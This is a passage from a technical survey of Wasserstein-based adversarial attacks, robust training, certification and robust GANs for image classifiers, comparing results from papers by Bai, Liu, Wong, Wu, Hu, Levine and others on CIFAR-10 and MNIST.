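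For several years, researchers who trained against distributional adversaries still tested their networks with pointwise attacks. In 2023, Bai and colleagues introduced a distributional attack, which divides one budget among all test images. The attack uses the first-order approximation from the previous section. If $\delta$ limits the root mean square of the distances moved, the worst-case loss $V(\delta)$ is about $V(0)+\delta\,\Upsilon$ for small $\delta$, where $\Upsilon$ is the root mean square of the gradient norms. (For attacks in the maximum norm, the gradient norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.) To achieve this increase, the adversary moves each image a distance of $\delta$ times its gradient norm divided by $\Upsilon$, in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

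If two images have gradient norms of 3 and 1 and $\delta=1$, then $\Upsilon=\sqrt5\approx2.24$, and the images move by 1.34 and 0.45. The average loss rises by about 2.24, compared with 2 if both images move by 1. The full attack repeats this kind of step 50 times and brings the attacked data set back into the Wasserstein ball after each one. At infinite order, every image has the same limit on how far it can move. With the maximum norm, the procedure then reduces to the fast gradient sign method for one step and to PGD for several.

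How the attacker divides the budget depends on the loss it maximises. Pointwise attacks often use the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It takes the correct label's score minus the highest other score, divides this by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and reverses the sign. The strongest attack in the comparison described earlier used a rectified DLR, which is zero on misclassified images.

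The attack was far weaker with the plain DLR than with the rectified version. At a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness levels, leading RobustBench networks had an average accuracy of 79.00% with the plain DLR and 45.46% with the rectified version. At a Euclidean budget of 1/2, average accuracy was 78.69% with the plain DLR, 74.62% with cross-entropy and 61.69% with the rectified version. The true worst-case accuracy may be lower still, because a better search can only reduce these figures.

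RobustBench ranks networks by their pointwise robustness, and their lower accuracy under the distributional attack exposed a weakness in that criterion. This result does not show that a network of the same size trained with WRM would have lost less accuracy.

### A fast estimate of robust accuracy

Attacks of this kind are slow. Each run took between 1 and 12 hours on a GPU, so Bai and colleagues also derived an estimate that needs little more than one gradient per image. Let $A$ be the accuracy without an attack, $A_\delta$ the accuracy under the worst attack, and $W(0)$ the average loss on misclassified images before the attack. Their lower bound is

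$$\frac{A_\delta}{A}\;\ge\;\frac{W(0)-V(\delta)}{W(0)-V(0)}+o(\delta).$$

Suppose a network classifies 90% of the images correctly, with an average loss of 0.2 on those and 2.2 on the others. Its overall loss is 0.4. If the attack can raise this to at most 0.6, and the average losses for correct and incorrect images stay the same, then at most 20% of the images can be misclassified. The accuracy under attack is therefore at least 80%, which matches the formula, since $0.9\times1.6/1.8=0.8$. The bound takes little computation if $V(\delta)$ is replaced with its first-order approximation. The accuracy after a single step of the attack gives an upper bound.

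For a batch of 100 images on the largest type of network, AutoAttack took 2,369 seconds, while computing both bounds took 1.46 seconds in total. For small attack budgets, the bounds bracketed the measured accuracies well across the 60 RobustBench networks for the maximum norm and the 20 for the Euclidean norm.

However, the lower bound is not a certificate. At a pointwise budget of 8/255, it was higher than the measured accuracy for some networks. Measured accuracy under an attack is always at least as high as accuracy under the worst possible attack, so the bound was wrong for those networks. The proof assumes that attacks within the budget rarely succeed, but they often succeed at 8/255, the distance at which RobustBench compares networks.

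### Training against the distributional attack

In their paper of February 2025, Bai and colleagues turned the attack into a training method. They kept the objective of TRADES but let the adversary share its budget across images:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\beta\sup_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x'))\big].$$

The supremum is over all ways $\pi$ of moving the images $x$ to $x'$ by a root-mean-square distance of at most $\delta$. The program uses the rectified DLR loss to find the attacked images but cross-entropy to update the weights, because the rectified loss is flat on misclassified images and so provides no gradient for correcting them.

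WRM gives up control of the radius so that it can attack each batch separately. Bai and colleagues keep the radius and give each batch the budget

$$\delta_B=\delta\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon},$$

where $\Upsilon_B$ is the root-mean-square gradient norm within the batch. If the gradients in a batch are 1.5 times as large as usual, its budget rises from 8/255 to 12/255. For fixed weights and batches of equal size, the squared budgets average out to $\delta^2$ over the data set. Since $\Upsilon$ changes with every update of the weights, the program estimates it each time from a random tenth of the training set.

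The resulting attack is weaker than one with access to all the data. It reduced the original TRADES network's accuracy to 63.99%, about halfway between the 57.56% under the full distributional attack and the 70.61% under the pointwise attack. On the two networks trained on generated images, it was almost as strong as the full attack.

Training from scratch against both kinds of adversary would have taken a lot of computation, so Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five networks from RobustBench for up to 20 epochs (passes through the training images). Two, the TRADES network and one by Chen and Lee, had been trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. The network by Gowal and colleagues had been trained with additional photographs, and the other two, by Cui and colleagues and by Wang, Pang and colleagues, with 20 million generated images. The fine-tuning used only CIFAR-10. The table gives test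 accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning, with a budget of 8/255 for both attacks.

| Network | No attack | Pointwise attack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Chen and Lee | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Cui and colleagues | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
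| Wang, Pang and colleagues | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Fine-tuning improved distributional robustness on all five networks, but each lost some accuracy on unaltered images. Pointwise robustness stayed about the same on average, rising on the two networks trained without extra data and falling on the three trained with it. For the two without extra data, the gains look worth the loss of accuracy. After fine-tuning, Chen and Lee's network withstood the distributional attack slightly better than Wang, Pang and colleagues' network had before fine-tuning, even though the latter had trained on 20 million extra images. Gowal and colleagues' network gained 1.15 points in distributional robustness but lost more than three points in both pointwise robustness and accuracy on unaltered images.

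Some of the accuracy losses were avoidable. Bai and colleagues tried several settings for each network and put the one with the highest accuracy under the distributional attack in their summary. For the network by Cui and colleagues, a smaller learning rate gave 57.46% accuracy under that attack, only 0.56 points less than the best setting. With this learning rate, the network kept 70.26% accuracy under the pointwise attack and 91.14% without an attack, so most users would probably prefer it.

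The results also depended on which layers were trained. Bai and colleagues either reset the last layer and trained only that, or added a little noise to all the weights and trained the whole network. Training only the last layer reduced both kinds of robustness in the TRADES network but worked best for the two networks with generated data.

The gains may be somewhat smaller than they look. The test used 20-step attacks from the same family as the training attacks, and there is no counterpart of AutoAttack for distributional adversaries that would detect a defence tuned to one attack. Some of the improvement in the first two networks may also come from 20 more epochs of adversarial training, regardless of the method.

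### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the first reduction of the learning rate, then declines for the rest of training. Ordinary training can usually continue for a long time without the network losing much test accuracy. Rice and colleagues drew attention to this decline, known as robust overfitting, in 2020, and found that common remedies such as data augmentation did no better than stopping early.

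Training against a Wasserstein adversary does not prevent robust overfitting, where accuracy under attack on test data falls as training continues. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs using Bui and colleagues' distributional version of PGD training. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 53.23% and ended at 46.60%. With standard PGD training, it peaked at 52.91% and ended at 45.16%.

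Liu and colleagues blame the limited sample. The Wasserstein adversary moves the training images but leaves each with a weight of $1/n$, and the true distribution may contain more of the difficult kinds of image than the training set does. They therefore let the adversary act twice. It first moves the images to a distribution $Q$ within a Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the training set, and then reweights them to a distribution $P$ with

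$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le s.$$

Because $Q$ is the first argument, the divergence becomes infinite if $P$ gives any image zero weight, so the adversary can reduce the weight of easy images but can't remove them.

The program attacks each batch with the method of Bui and colleagues, then solves a small convex problem for the weights. Suppose a batch has two images, with losses of 0.2 and 2 after the attack. At the default budget of $s=0.1$, the weight of the image with the higher loss can rise from 0.5 to 0.71, which raises the batch loss from 1.1 to 1.48. The reweighting takes little time. An epoch took 71.1 seconds, compared with 70.5 for the method of Bui and colleagues and 63.1 for standard PGD training.

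The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 under the ten-step attack with a budget of 8/255. "Peak" is the highest accuracy under attack during training, and "End" is the accuracy after the last epoch. The method of Bennouna and colleagues also uses a KL ball, but combines it with a pointwise attack.

| Training method | No attack | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% |
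| Bui and colleagues | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% |
| Bennouna and colleagues | 83.95% | 51.23% | 47.32% |
| Liu and colleagues | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% |
| TRADES | 82.69% | 53.54% | 51.07% |

Liu and colleagues' method reduced the decline from 7.75 points with PGD training to 3.36. It reduced the decline from 6.83 points to 2.61 on a larger network, and from 7.50 to 5.86 on CIFAR-100. It also had the highest accuracy of the first four methods under AutoAttack, at 44.06%, compared with 41.62% for PGD training and 42.81% for Bui and colleagues' method.

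Reweighting compares less favourably when training is stopped at the right time, because its peak robust accuracy is lower than that of PGD training or the method of Bui and colleagues, by about one point here and nearly two on the larger network. It makes the choice of epoch less important but does not produce a more robust network than early stopping would. Plain TRADES also ended with higher robust accuracy, at 51.07%, but slightly lower accuracy on unaltered images. Liu and colleagues also combined their reweighting with TRADES and report less overfitting, but the peak stayed at about 53.6%.

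A larger reweighting budget reduces overfitting further and costs more accuracy. At $s=0.2$, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 80.4%.

The title promises a proof, and there is one, but it does not apply at the settings of the experiments. The theorem bounds the true risk by the training objective with probability at least

$$1-e^{-sn}\Big(\frac4u\Big)^{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of balls of radius $u$ needed to cover the space of possible data points. For CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon=8/255$ in the maximum norm and the labels ignored, $u$ is about 0.016, or four brightness levels. With 50,000 images and $s=0.1$, the bound is positive only if about 900 such balls cover every image that could occur. Two different photographs almost never agree to within four levels at every pixel, so the training set alone would need far more.

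Liu and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of only about 26. But even two balls in each of 26 directions would make about 67 million balls. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

### Attacks and sampling error in logistic regression

For linear models, one can protect against an attacker and a small sample at once without any approximate search. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, give the two problems separate budgets. An attacker may move each test input by up to $\alpha$, while a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ covers the difference between the training set and the true distribution. If labels are fixed and both budgets use the Euclidean norm, the worst-case risk is

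$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\theta^\top x_i+\alpha\|\theta\|}\big)+\varepsilon\|\theta\|,$$

with labels $y_i=\pm1$. The attacker reduces every margin by $\alpha\|\theta\|$, and the ball adds the penalty on large weights that the first section derived for logistic regression. The whole expression is convex in $\theta$, so a standard solver finds the optimum.

Selvi and colleagues let the adversary change labels at a finite cost. They see the fixed labels of standard adversarial training as one of the main causes of robust overfitting, because sampling error affects labels as well as inputs.

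They also make the worst case less pessimistic by using a second data set, such as data from another region or period. The true distribution must then lie in both of two balls, one around each data set, so the adversary can choose only from their intersection. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with a single example in each set, so they solve a convex relaxation. On ten small public data sets with $\alpha=0.05$, the version with two balls always had the lowest test error, followed by the version with one ball and then ordinary logistic regression. Each model trained on only 15% of the data, a setting in which protection against sampling error should help most.

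### The strongest CIFAR-10 networks

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The top two networks score 71.07% and 70.69% in a copy of the table in *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on Nicholas Carlini's website. Both come from papers published in 2023. The copy probably dates from 2024, so the record may well be higher by now.

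Wasserstein methods seem to have contributed little to these results. One of the two papers is about the architecture of robust networks, and the other is about using better generated images for adversarial training. Both networks used 50 million generated images. Pointwise training corresponds to a Wasserstein ball of infinite order, but the method existed before this equivalence was used to explain it.

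The gains from finite-order methods are also small by comparison. Bui and colleagues gained less than one point under AutoAttack, and Liu and colleagues gained 2.4 points over PGD training without early stopping. Bai and colleagues tested the network by Wang, Pang and colleagues, a smaller version of the one in second place on the leaderboard. It led the TRADES network by 13.6 points under the pointwise attack but by only 9.2 points under the distributional attack. Its accuracy fell by 18.5 points from the first attack to the second, compared with 14.1 for TRADES, so progress on the leaderboard has carried over only partly to an adversary that can share its perturbation budget across examples.

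## When the Wasserstein ball surrounds a single image

So far, the Wasserstein ball has surrounded a distribution of data, and the adversary has moved whole images. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) apply the same distance to a single image. They treat the image as a distribution of brightness over its pixels, and their adversary moves brightness from pixel to pixel. Researchers use the term "Wasserstein attacks" for both settings, although most guarantees hold in only one of them.

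| | Ball around a data distribution | Ball around one image |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | A share of the examples | A share of the image's brightness |
| From where to where | From one image to another | From one pixel to another |
| Usual transport cost | Squared Euclidean distance between images | Distance in pixels |
| Limit | Average over all examples | Separate for each image |

To compare two images $x$ and $x'$, we divide the pixel values of each by their sum, so that they add up to 1. As for data distributions, the distance $W(x,x')$ is the minimum of $\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}$ over all transport plans $\Pi$ from $x$ to $x'$, where $\Pi_{ij}$ is the brightness moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between the two pixels. The attacker may choose any $x'$ with $W(x,x')\le\varepsilon$. Because this limit applies to each image separately, the attack is pointwise,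 with an unusual measure of perturbation size.

### A line that moves by one pixel

A black image of 5 × 5 pixels has a white vertical line in its second column. If the line moves one column to the right, five pixels change from 1 to 0 and five from 0 to 1, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. Moving the line three columns gives the same distance, and erasing it gives a smaller one, $\sqrt{5}\approx2.24$.

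The image-level Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first shift and 3 for the second, because all the brightness moves by that many pixels. The main argument for the new threat model is that this distance is closer to how people judge such changes. An attacker cannot erase the line at any radius, because the attacker can only move brightness.

A radius of 0.1 allows a tenth of the image's brightness to move by one pixel. In the example, that is half the brightness of one of the five white pixels, so shifting the whole line by one pixel falls far outside the ball.

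### The projected Sinkhorn attack

The attack is a form of PGD, but projecting back into the Wasserstein ball is harder than projecting into a Euclidean ball, which takes only a simple formula. The Wasserstein projection requires finding the nearest image $z$ in the ball together with a transport plan that reaches it. For MNIST, a plan has $784^2$, or about 615,000, entries.

Wong and colleagues make this manageable with an entropy term. If $w$ is the image after the gradient step, they solve

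$$\min_{z,\Pi}\;\tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2+\kappa\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij},$$

where $\Pi$ must carry the original image to $z$ at a cost of at most $\varepsilon$. The solution always has the form $\Pi_{ij}=a_i\,e^{-\psi C_{ij}}\,b_j$. The program therefore needs only two numbers per pixel and one price $\psi$ for transport, 1,569 numbers in all for MNIST. It finds them as follows:

1. Shift every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This gives $w$.
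2. Set each $a_i$ so that pixel $i$ sends out exactly the brightness it has in the original image.
3. Set each $b_j$ so that the brightness arriving at pixel $j$ equals $z_j=w_j-\kappa\log b_j$.
4. Raise $\psi$ if the plan costs more than $\varepsilon$, and lower it if the plan costs less.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers settle, then return to step 1 with $z$ as the current image.

This alternation between senders and receivers is Sinkhorn's algorithm with an extra step to update the Lagrange multiplier on the transport limit. The full attack runs for up to 200 rounds, enlarging the ball every ten rounds until the network misclassifies the image.

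To save more time, the program lets brightness move only within a 5 × 5 square around each pixel, and never between colour channels. A transport plan for MNIST then has fewer than 20,000 entries. Every image the program produces is still allowed under the full threat model, but it cannot find images that require moving brightness more than two pixels horizontally or vertically.

On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at radius 0.1. Adversarial training against the same attack raised accuracy at that radius to 76%.

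### What the approximate projection missed

The 76% was far too optimistic. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) tested the projection on two random 400-pixel images that were 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should leave them exactly 0.5 apart. The approximate method left them between 0.267 and 0.437 apart, depending on the weight of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the method still pulled it to a distance of 0.555 or less.

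The entropy term causes this by rewarding transport plans that spread brightness widely over plans that leave it in place. During an attack, each projection moves the image back towards the original, so small gradient steps make almost no progress. Lowering $\kappa$ reduces the problem, but the computation overflows if $\kappa$ is too low.

Wu and colleagues search over transport plans directly. Each pixel of the altered image is the sum of the brightness that arrives there, so the loss is a function of the plan. The only constraints are on the brightness each pixel sends out and the total transport cost. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier on the total cost, the projection splits into a separate small problem for each sending pixel. The program then finds the right multiplier by bisection, usually in 15 steps. As in the duality result for data distributions, a single multiplier replaces the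 budget constraint.

Their second attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which avoids projections. At each step, it finds the permitted plan that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, and mixes it with the current plan. It also adds a little entropic regularisation, because without it rounding errors can produce a plan that exceeds the budget. Each inner iteration is two to three times as fast as an inner iteration of the exact projection.

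The table shows accuracy in per cent under the three attacks, with a radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10. The approximate attack uses the smallest $\kappa$ that ran without numerical failure.

| Network | Approximate projection | Exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 95.2 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| MNIST, trained by Wong and colleagues | 93.8 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| MNIST, trained by Wu and colleagues | 94.5 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
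| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 65.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trained by Wong and colleagues | 81.0 | 42.2 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trained by Wu and colleagues | 80.1 | 56.8 | 62.6 |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network thus fails at a twentieth of the radius that the first attack needed. The adversarially trained network's accuracy falls to about 41% at radius 0.005, so its true accuracy at 0.1 must be far below 76%. On MNIST, training against the weak attack left the network much more vulnerable to the strong one than ordinary training did. Wu and colleagues also attacked an ImageNet classifier on 100 photographs, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 7% at radius 0.005.

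They also explain why the changes in Wong and colleagues' attacks trace the outlines of objects. The entropy term makes every pixel spread brightness over its neighbours. In flat regions these exchanges cancel, but at edges there is a net flow from the bright side to the dark side. Wong and colleagues had attributed the outlines to the Wasserstein distance, but the exact attacks move brightness at only a few pixels, and the outlines reappear when the entropy weight is increased.

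### Brightness, clipping and natural distortions

A few months earlier, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, had found a flaw in the definition. It divides each image by its total brightness, so the Wasserstein distance between an image and a dimmed copy is zero. When they divided the pixel values of MNIST images by 30, the adversarially trained network misclassified 86% of the dimmed images. Their revised definition requires both images to have the same total brightness.

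Moving brightness onto a pixel can also push its value above the upper limit of 1. The first attack clipped such values, which removes brightness, so the resulting image may lie outside the ball. This mattered little while the attack used less than half its budget, but with stronger attacks, Hu and colleagues found that clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average. They built the pixel limit into the Sinkhorn steps. Wu and colleagues instead repair the transport plan at the end, which weakens the attack considerably. On the ordinary MNIST network at radius 0.1, the repair raised accuracy from 42.6% to 63.4%.

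The repair sometimes goes wrong. On Wong and colleagues' MNIST network, accuracy under the repaired Frank-Wolfe attack rose from 4.8% at radius 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. The worst-case accuracy can't rise as the ball grows, so the attack must have missed many adversarial images at the larger radius.

Hu and colleagues strengthened the attack by taking larger steps that follow the gradient itself, instead of using only its signs, as the original did. At a radius of about 0.26, Wong and colleagues' MNIST network was 91% accurate under the original attack and 8% accurate under the new one.

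They then tested whether training against their attack helps with the everyday distortions that had motivated the threat model, and found that it mostly doesn't. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a slight blur rose from 35.1% to 69.5%, and accuracy under 20-degree rotations rose by a smaller amount. But accuracy on images shifted by 5% of their width fell from 94.5% to 84.0%, about the same loss as on unaltered images. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did worse under nearly every distortion.

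The radii largely explain this. Rotating an MNIST digit by 5 degrees has an average image-level cost of 0.5, and shifting it by 5% of the width has a cost of 1.0. There is no reason to expect networks that already perform poorly at much smaller radii to withstand such changes. Hu and colleagues suggest restricting the adversary to smooth movements, in which neighbouring pixels move in similar directions, but their constraint is not convex and cannot be used with the existing algorithms.

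### Adding noise to the flow between pixels

Certificates are harder to obtain for this threat than for limits on each pixel. Many methods bound the range of every pixel separately and propagate the ranges through the network. If the radius is large enough to let the adversary blacken any one pixel, all of the ranges become very wide, even though the adversary could change only one pixel that much. Wong and colleagues found that such bounds quickly become useless.

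Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, adapt randomised smoothing instead. They describe the difference between two images by a flow $\delta$, which lists how much brightness crosses each border between adjacent pixels. A long move is a chain of such crossings. If pixel distance counts horizontal plus vertical steps, the Wasserstein distance is therefore

$$W(x,x')=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_1,$$

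over all flows that turn $x$ into $x'$, where $\|\delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute flows. For the line that moved one column, the flow is 0.2 across each of five borders, 1 in total.

A limit on $\|\delta\|_1$ is a kind of constraint that smoothing can already handle. The program draws random Laplace noise for every border, moves that much brightness across, and takes the usual majority vote over noisy copies. If the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes under noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, no attack within

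$$\varepsilon=\frac{\sigma}{4}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

can change the vote. (This version uses straight-line pixel distances, as the attacks do.) With $\sigma=0.01$ and $p=0.99$, the certified radius is 0.0115.

Noise on flows also damages the image less than noise on pixels. In a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, independent pixel noise adds a variance of $100\sigma^2$ to the total brightness. Flow noise adds only $40\sigma^2$, because exchanges inside the patch cancel, leaving only the flows across the 40 pixel edges on its boundary.

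On MNIST, the best median certified radius was 0.0132, with 98% of unaltered images classified correctly. Smoothing the pixels directly gave at most 0.0062. On CIFAR-10, the best median was 0.000223, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 77.6%. The pixel values of a typical MNIST image add up to about 100, so the median radius covers moving roughly one fully white pixel by one place. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, it covers moving about a third of one fully bright value in one colour channel by one place.

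More votes would help only slightly. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies agree, the 95% lower limit on $p$ is 0.9997, which at $\sigma=0.01$ gives a radius of 0.02. More noise would increase this maximum radius, but the network then misclassifies too many of the noisy copies. At $\sigma=0.05$, the median certified radius on MNIST was zero.

The smoothed MNIST network withstood attacks at radii up to about a hundred times its certified radii. But Levine and Feizi used the original projected Sinkhorn attack, so part of that gap probably reflects the attack's weakness. That weakness probably also partly explains why they found that adversarial training did better than smoothing at large radii. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applies both the attack and the smoothing to time series, where smoothing improved accuracy a little against small attacks but gave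 no reasonable defence at a radius of about 0.06.

### Which guarantees carry over

In recent papers, "Wasserstein ball" mostly means the ball around a data distribution. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) starts from that ball and its penalised form. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) presents an attack that can split an example's weight among several altered copies, whereas the attack of Bai and colleagues moves each example without splitting it. The attack in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2025) also targets distributional effects that changes to individual samples can miss, although its name resembles that of projected Sinkhorn.

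A WRM certificate covers very small image-level attacks. Levine and Feizi prove that the absolute pixel changes to a normalised image sum to at most twice the Wasserstein distance. Since no pixel can change by more than 1, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ on an image whose pixel values sum to $S$ has a squared Euclidean length of at most $2\varepsilon S$. With $S=100$, a data-level ball of radius $\rho=1$ therefore contains every image-level attack of size 0.005, but an attack of size 0.1 may need $\rho=20$.

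The certificate is too loose to be useful for shifts and rotations. Hu and colleagues measured an average Euclidean distance of 5.2 for an MNIST digit shifted by 5% of the width. At the penalty of 0.37 from the main WRM experiment, the certificate bounds the loss on such an image by the original image's surrogate loss plus 10, but an image can be misclassified at a loss of only 0.693.

An image-level certificate can exclude very small Euclidean changes. Making a single pixel slightly brighter changes the total brightness, so the altered image is outside the ball at every radius. Random noise is a problem even if the total is fixed. *Quantifying the noise sensitivity of the Wasserstein metric for images* (2025) gives a lower bound on the expected distance between two noisy copies of an image. For an MNIST-sized image with $S=100$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the bound is about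 0.044, more than three times the best median certificate, while the Euclidean distance between the copies is only about 0.4. Certifying each image at one fixed radius also doesn't limit the damage from an adversary who can change some images less in order to change others more.

One could combine the two threats by using the image-level distance as the transport cost between images in WRM. The duality result allows very general costs, so the surrogate loss would still be the right quantity to minimise, but the convergence theorem would not apply. The image-level distance grows linearly along any fixed direction of change, so the penalty adds no curvature, and no value of $\gamma$ can cancel upward curvature in the loss. Squaring the distance does not fully solve this, for the same reason as with the squared maximum norm.

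## Wasserstein balls around real and generated data in a GAN

A discriminator compares two distributions, and an adversary can tamper with either. An adversary against the discriminator makes real and generated data look alike, which reduces the difference between a critic's average scores on them. An adversary against the generator makes the real data harder to imitate, which increases that difference. Applying WRM to a discriminator means training it against the first adversary.

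### How much of the critic's advantage survives

Let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance between the real data $P_r$ and the generated data $P_G$, with the plain distance as the cost. The adversary may replace $P_r$ with any $P$ within a distance $\rho$, and $P_G$ with any $Q$ within $\rho$. If the critic $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the value of the game is

$$\max_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\;\min_{P,\,Q}\;\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big\}=\max\{0,\;W-2\rho\}.$$

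Moving data by an average distance of $\rho$ changes the average score of the critic that attains $W$ without an adversary by at most $\rho$. The adversary can therefore lower that critic's average on real data by at most $\rho$ and raise its average on generated data by at most $\rho$, so the critic still gets at least $W-2\rho$. A constant critic always gets 0, so the better of the two guarantees at least $\max(W-2\rho, 0)$.

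The adversary can also hold every critic to this value. It exchanges a share $t$ of the real data for generated data, and the same share of the generated data for real data:

$$P=(1-t)P_r+tP_G,\qquad Q=(1-t)P_G+tP_r.$$

Each exchange has a transport cost of $tW$, so the budget allows $t=\rho/W$. For every critic,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]=(1-2t)\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_r}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{P_G}[f]\big)\le(1-2t)W=W-2\rho.$$

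If $W$ is at most $2\rho$, the adversary can choose $t=1/2$. The two distributions are then identical and no critic gets more than 0.

Under WRM's squared cost, moving every image a little uses less of the budget than exchanging a few. A budget of $\rho$ then allows an average movement of at most $\sqrt\rho$ in each distribution, so the critic's gap between real and generated images is still at least $W-2\sqrt\rho$.

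In the example of the two parallel lines at distance $a$, a plain-distance budget of $\rho=0.2$ gives a value of $a-0.4$ as long as $a$ is above 0.4. The generator's gradient and the best critic are then the same as without the adversary, so robust training has no benefit for a perfectly trained 1-Lipschitz critic while the balls are apart. Once they overlap, only a constant critic is optimal, because the adversary can push the score difference of any other critic below zero. The generator's gradient is then zero, although its line may still be almost 0.4 from the real one.

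The adversary is more useful when the discriminator has no Lipschitz limit. In *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Gao and Xie (2021) put a Wasserstein ball around each of two small samples and look for the test that best distinguishes the two distributions in the worst case. For a fixed pair of distributions, the lowest possible sum of the two error rates is 1 minus their total variation distance, so the adversary chooses the pair that is closest in total variation. Xie and colleagues prove that the adversary only has to move mass between existing data points, which makes the search a finite convex problem. They also show that it makes no difference whether the test or the adversary's pair is chosen first.

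For the two lines at distance $a$, the adversary reduces the total variation distance from 1 to $1-2\rho/a$. With $\rho=0.1$, this is 0.8 at $a=1$ and 0.6 at $a=0.5$. Without the adversary, it is 1 at every nonzero $a$, so the generator gets no signal about whether it is getting closer. The adversary restores that signal until the balls meet at $a=2\rho$, where the total variation distance reaches 0.

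A pointwise adversary has a similar threshold for each pair of images. If it can move every image by up to $\varepsilon$, it can make a real and a generated image identical when they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. A classifier can then classify at most one of them correctly, and *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) uses such pairs to derive a minimum error rate for all classifiers. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) expresses the lowest achievable error rate as a transport cost and describes when no classifier can beat random guessing. A successful GAN generator puts the discriminator in this position, because each real image can be paired with a nearby generated one.

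### The Robust GAN algorithm

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Generative Adversarial Network*, put Wasserstein balls around the real images, the generated images and the generator's input noise. (Rob-GAN, a method by Liu and Hsieh with a similar name, trains the generator and discriminator together with an attacker.) They want the discriminator to do well on the data that are hardest to tell apart. The matching objective is

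$$\max_D\Big\{\inf_{P:\,W_c(P,P_r)\le\rho_r}\mathbb{E}_P[\log D(x)]+\inf_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P_G)\le\rho_g}\mathbb{E}_Q[\log(1-D(x))]\Big\}.$$

The paper has suprema in place of the two infima. With suprema, the adversary would help the discriminator by making the classes easier to separate. The penalised version in the same paper has the correct signs. For a real image $x$ and a generated image $G(z)$, the adversary minimises

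$$\log D(x+r_1)+\log\big(1-D(G(z)+r_2)\big)+\lambda_d\big(\|r_1\|_2^2+\|r_2\|_2^2\big).$$

The printed algorithm has two more reversed signs, in the search for the worst noise and in the discriminator's update. With the signs corrected, each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of real images and a batch of noise vectors, and generate an image from each vector.
2. For each real image, find the change of length 1 that lowers the discriminator's output most. For each generated image, find the one that raises it most.
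3. For each noise vector, find the change of length 1 that makes the resulting image look least real to the discriminator.
4. Rescale the changes to length $\varepsilon_2=4$ for images and $\varepsilon_1=0.01$ for noise.
5. Update both networks on their ordinary losses plus 0.1 times their losses on the perturbed inputs.

Steps 2 and 3 fix the length of $r$, so the term $\lambda_d\|r\|_2^2$ does not affect the choice of $r$. Robust GAN therefore runs a pointwise attack, although its derivation starts from the penalised form of WRM. Unlike in WRM, every image moves by the same distance, 4, even if the discriminator already misclassifies it or a shorter move would do more damage. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is common for GANs, a move of this length spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 9 of the 255 brightness levels.

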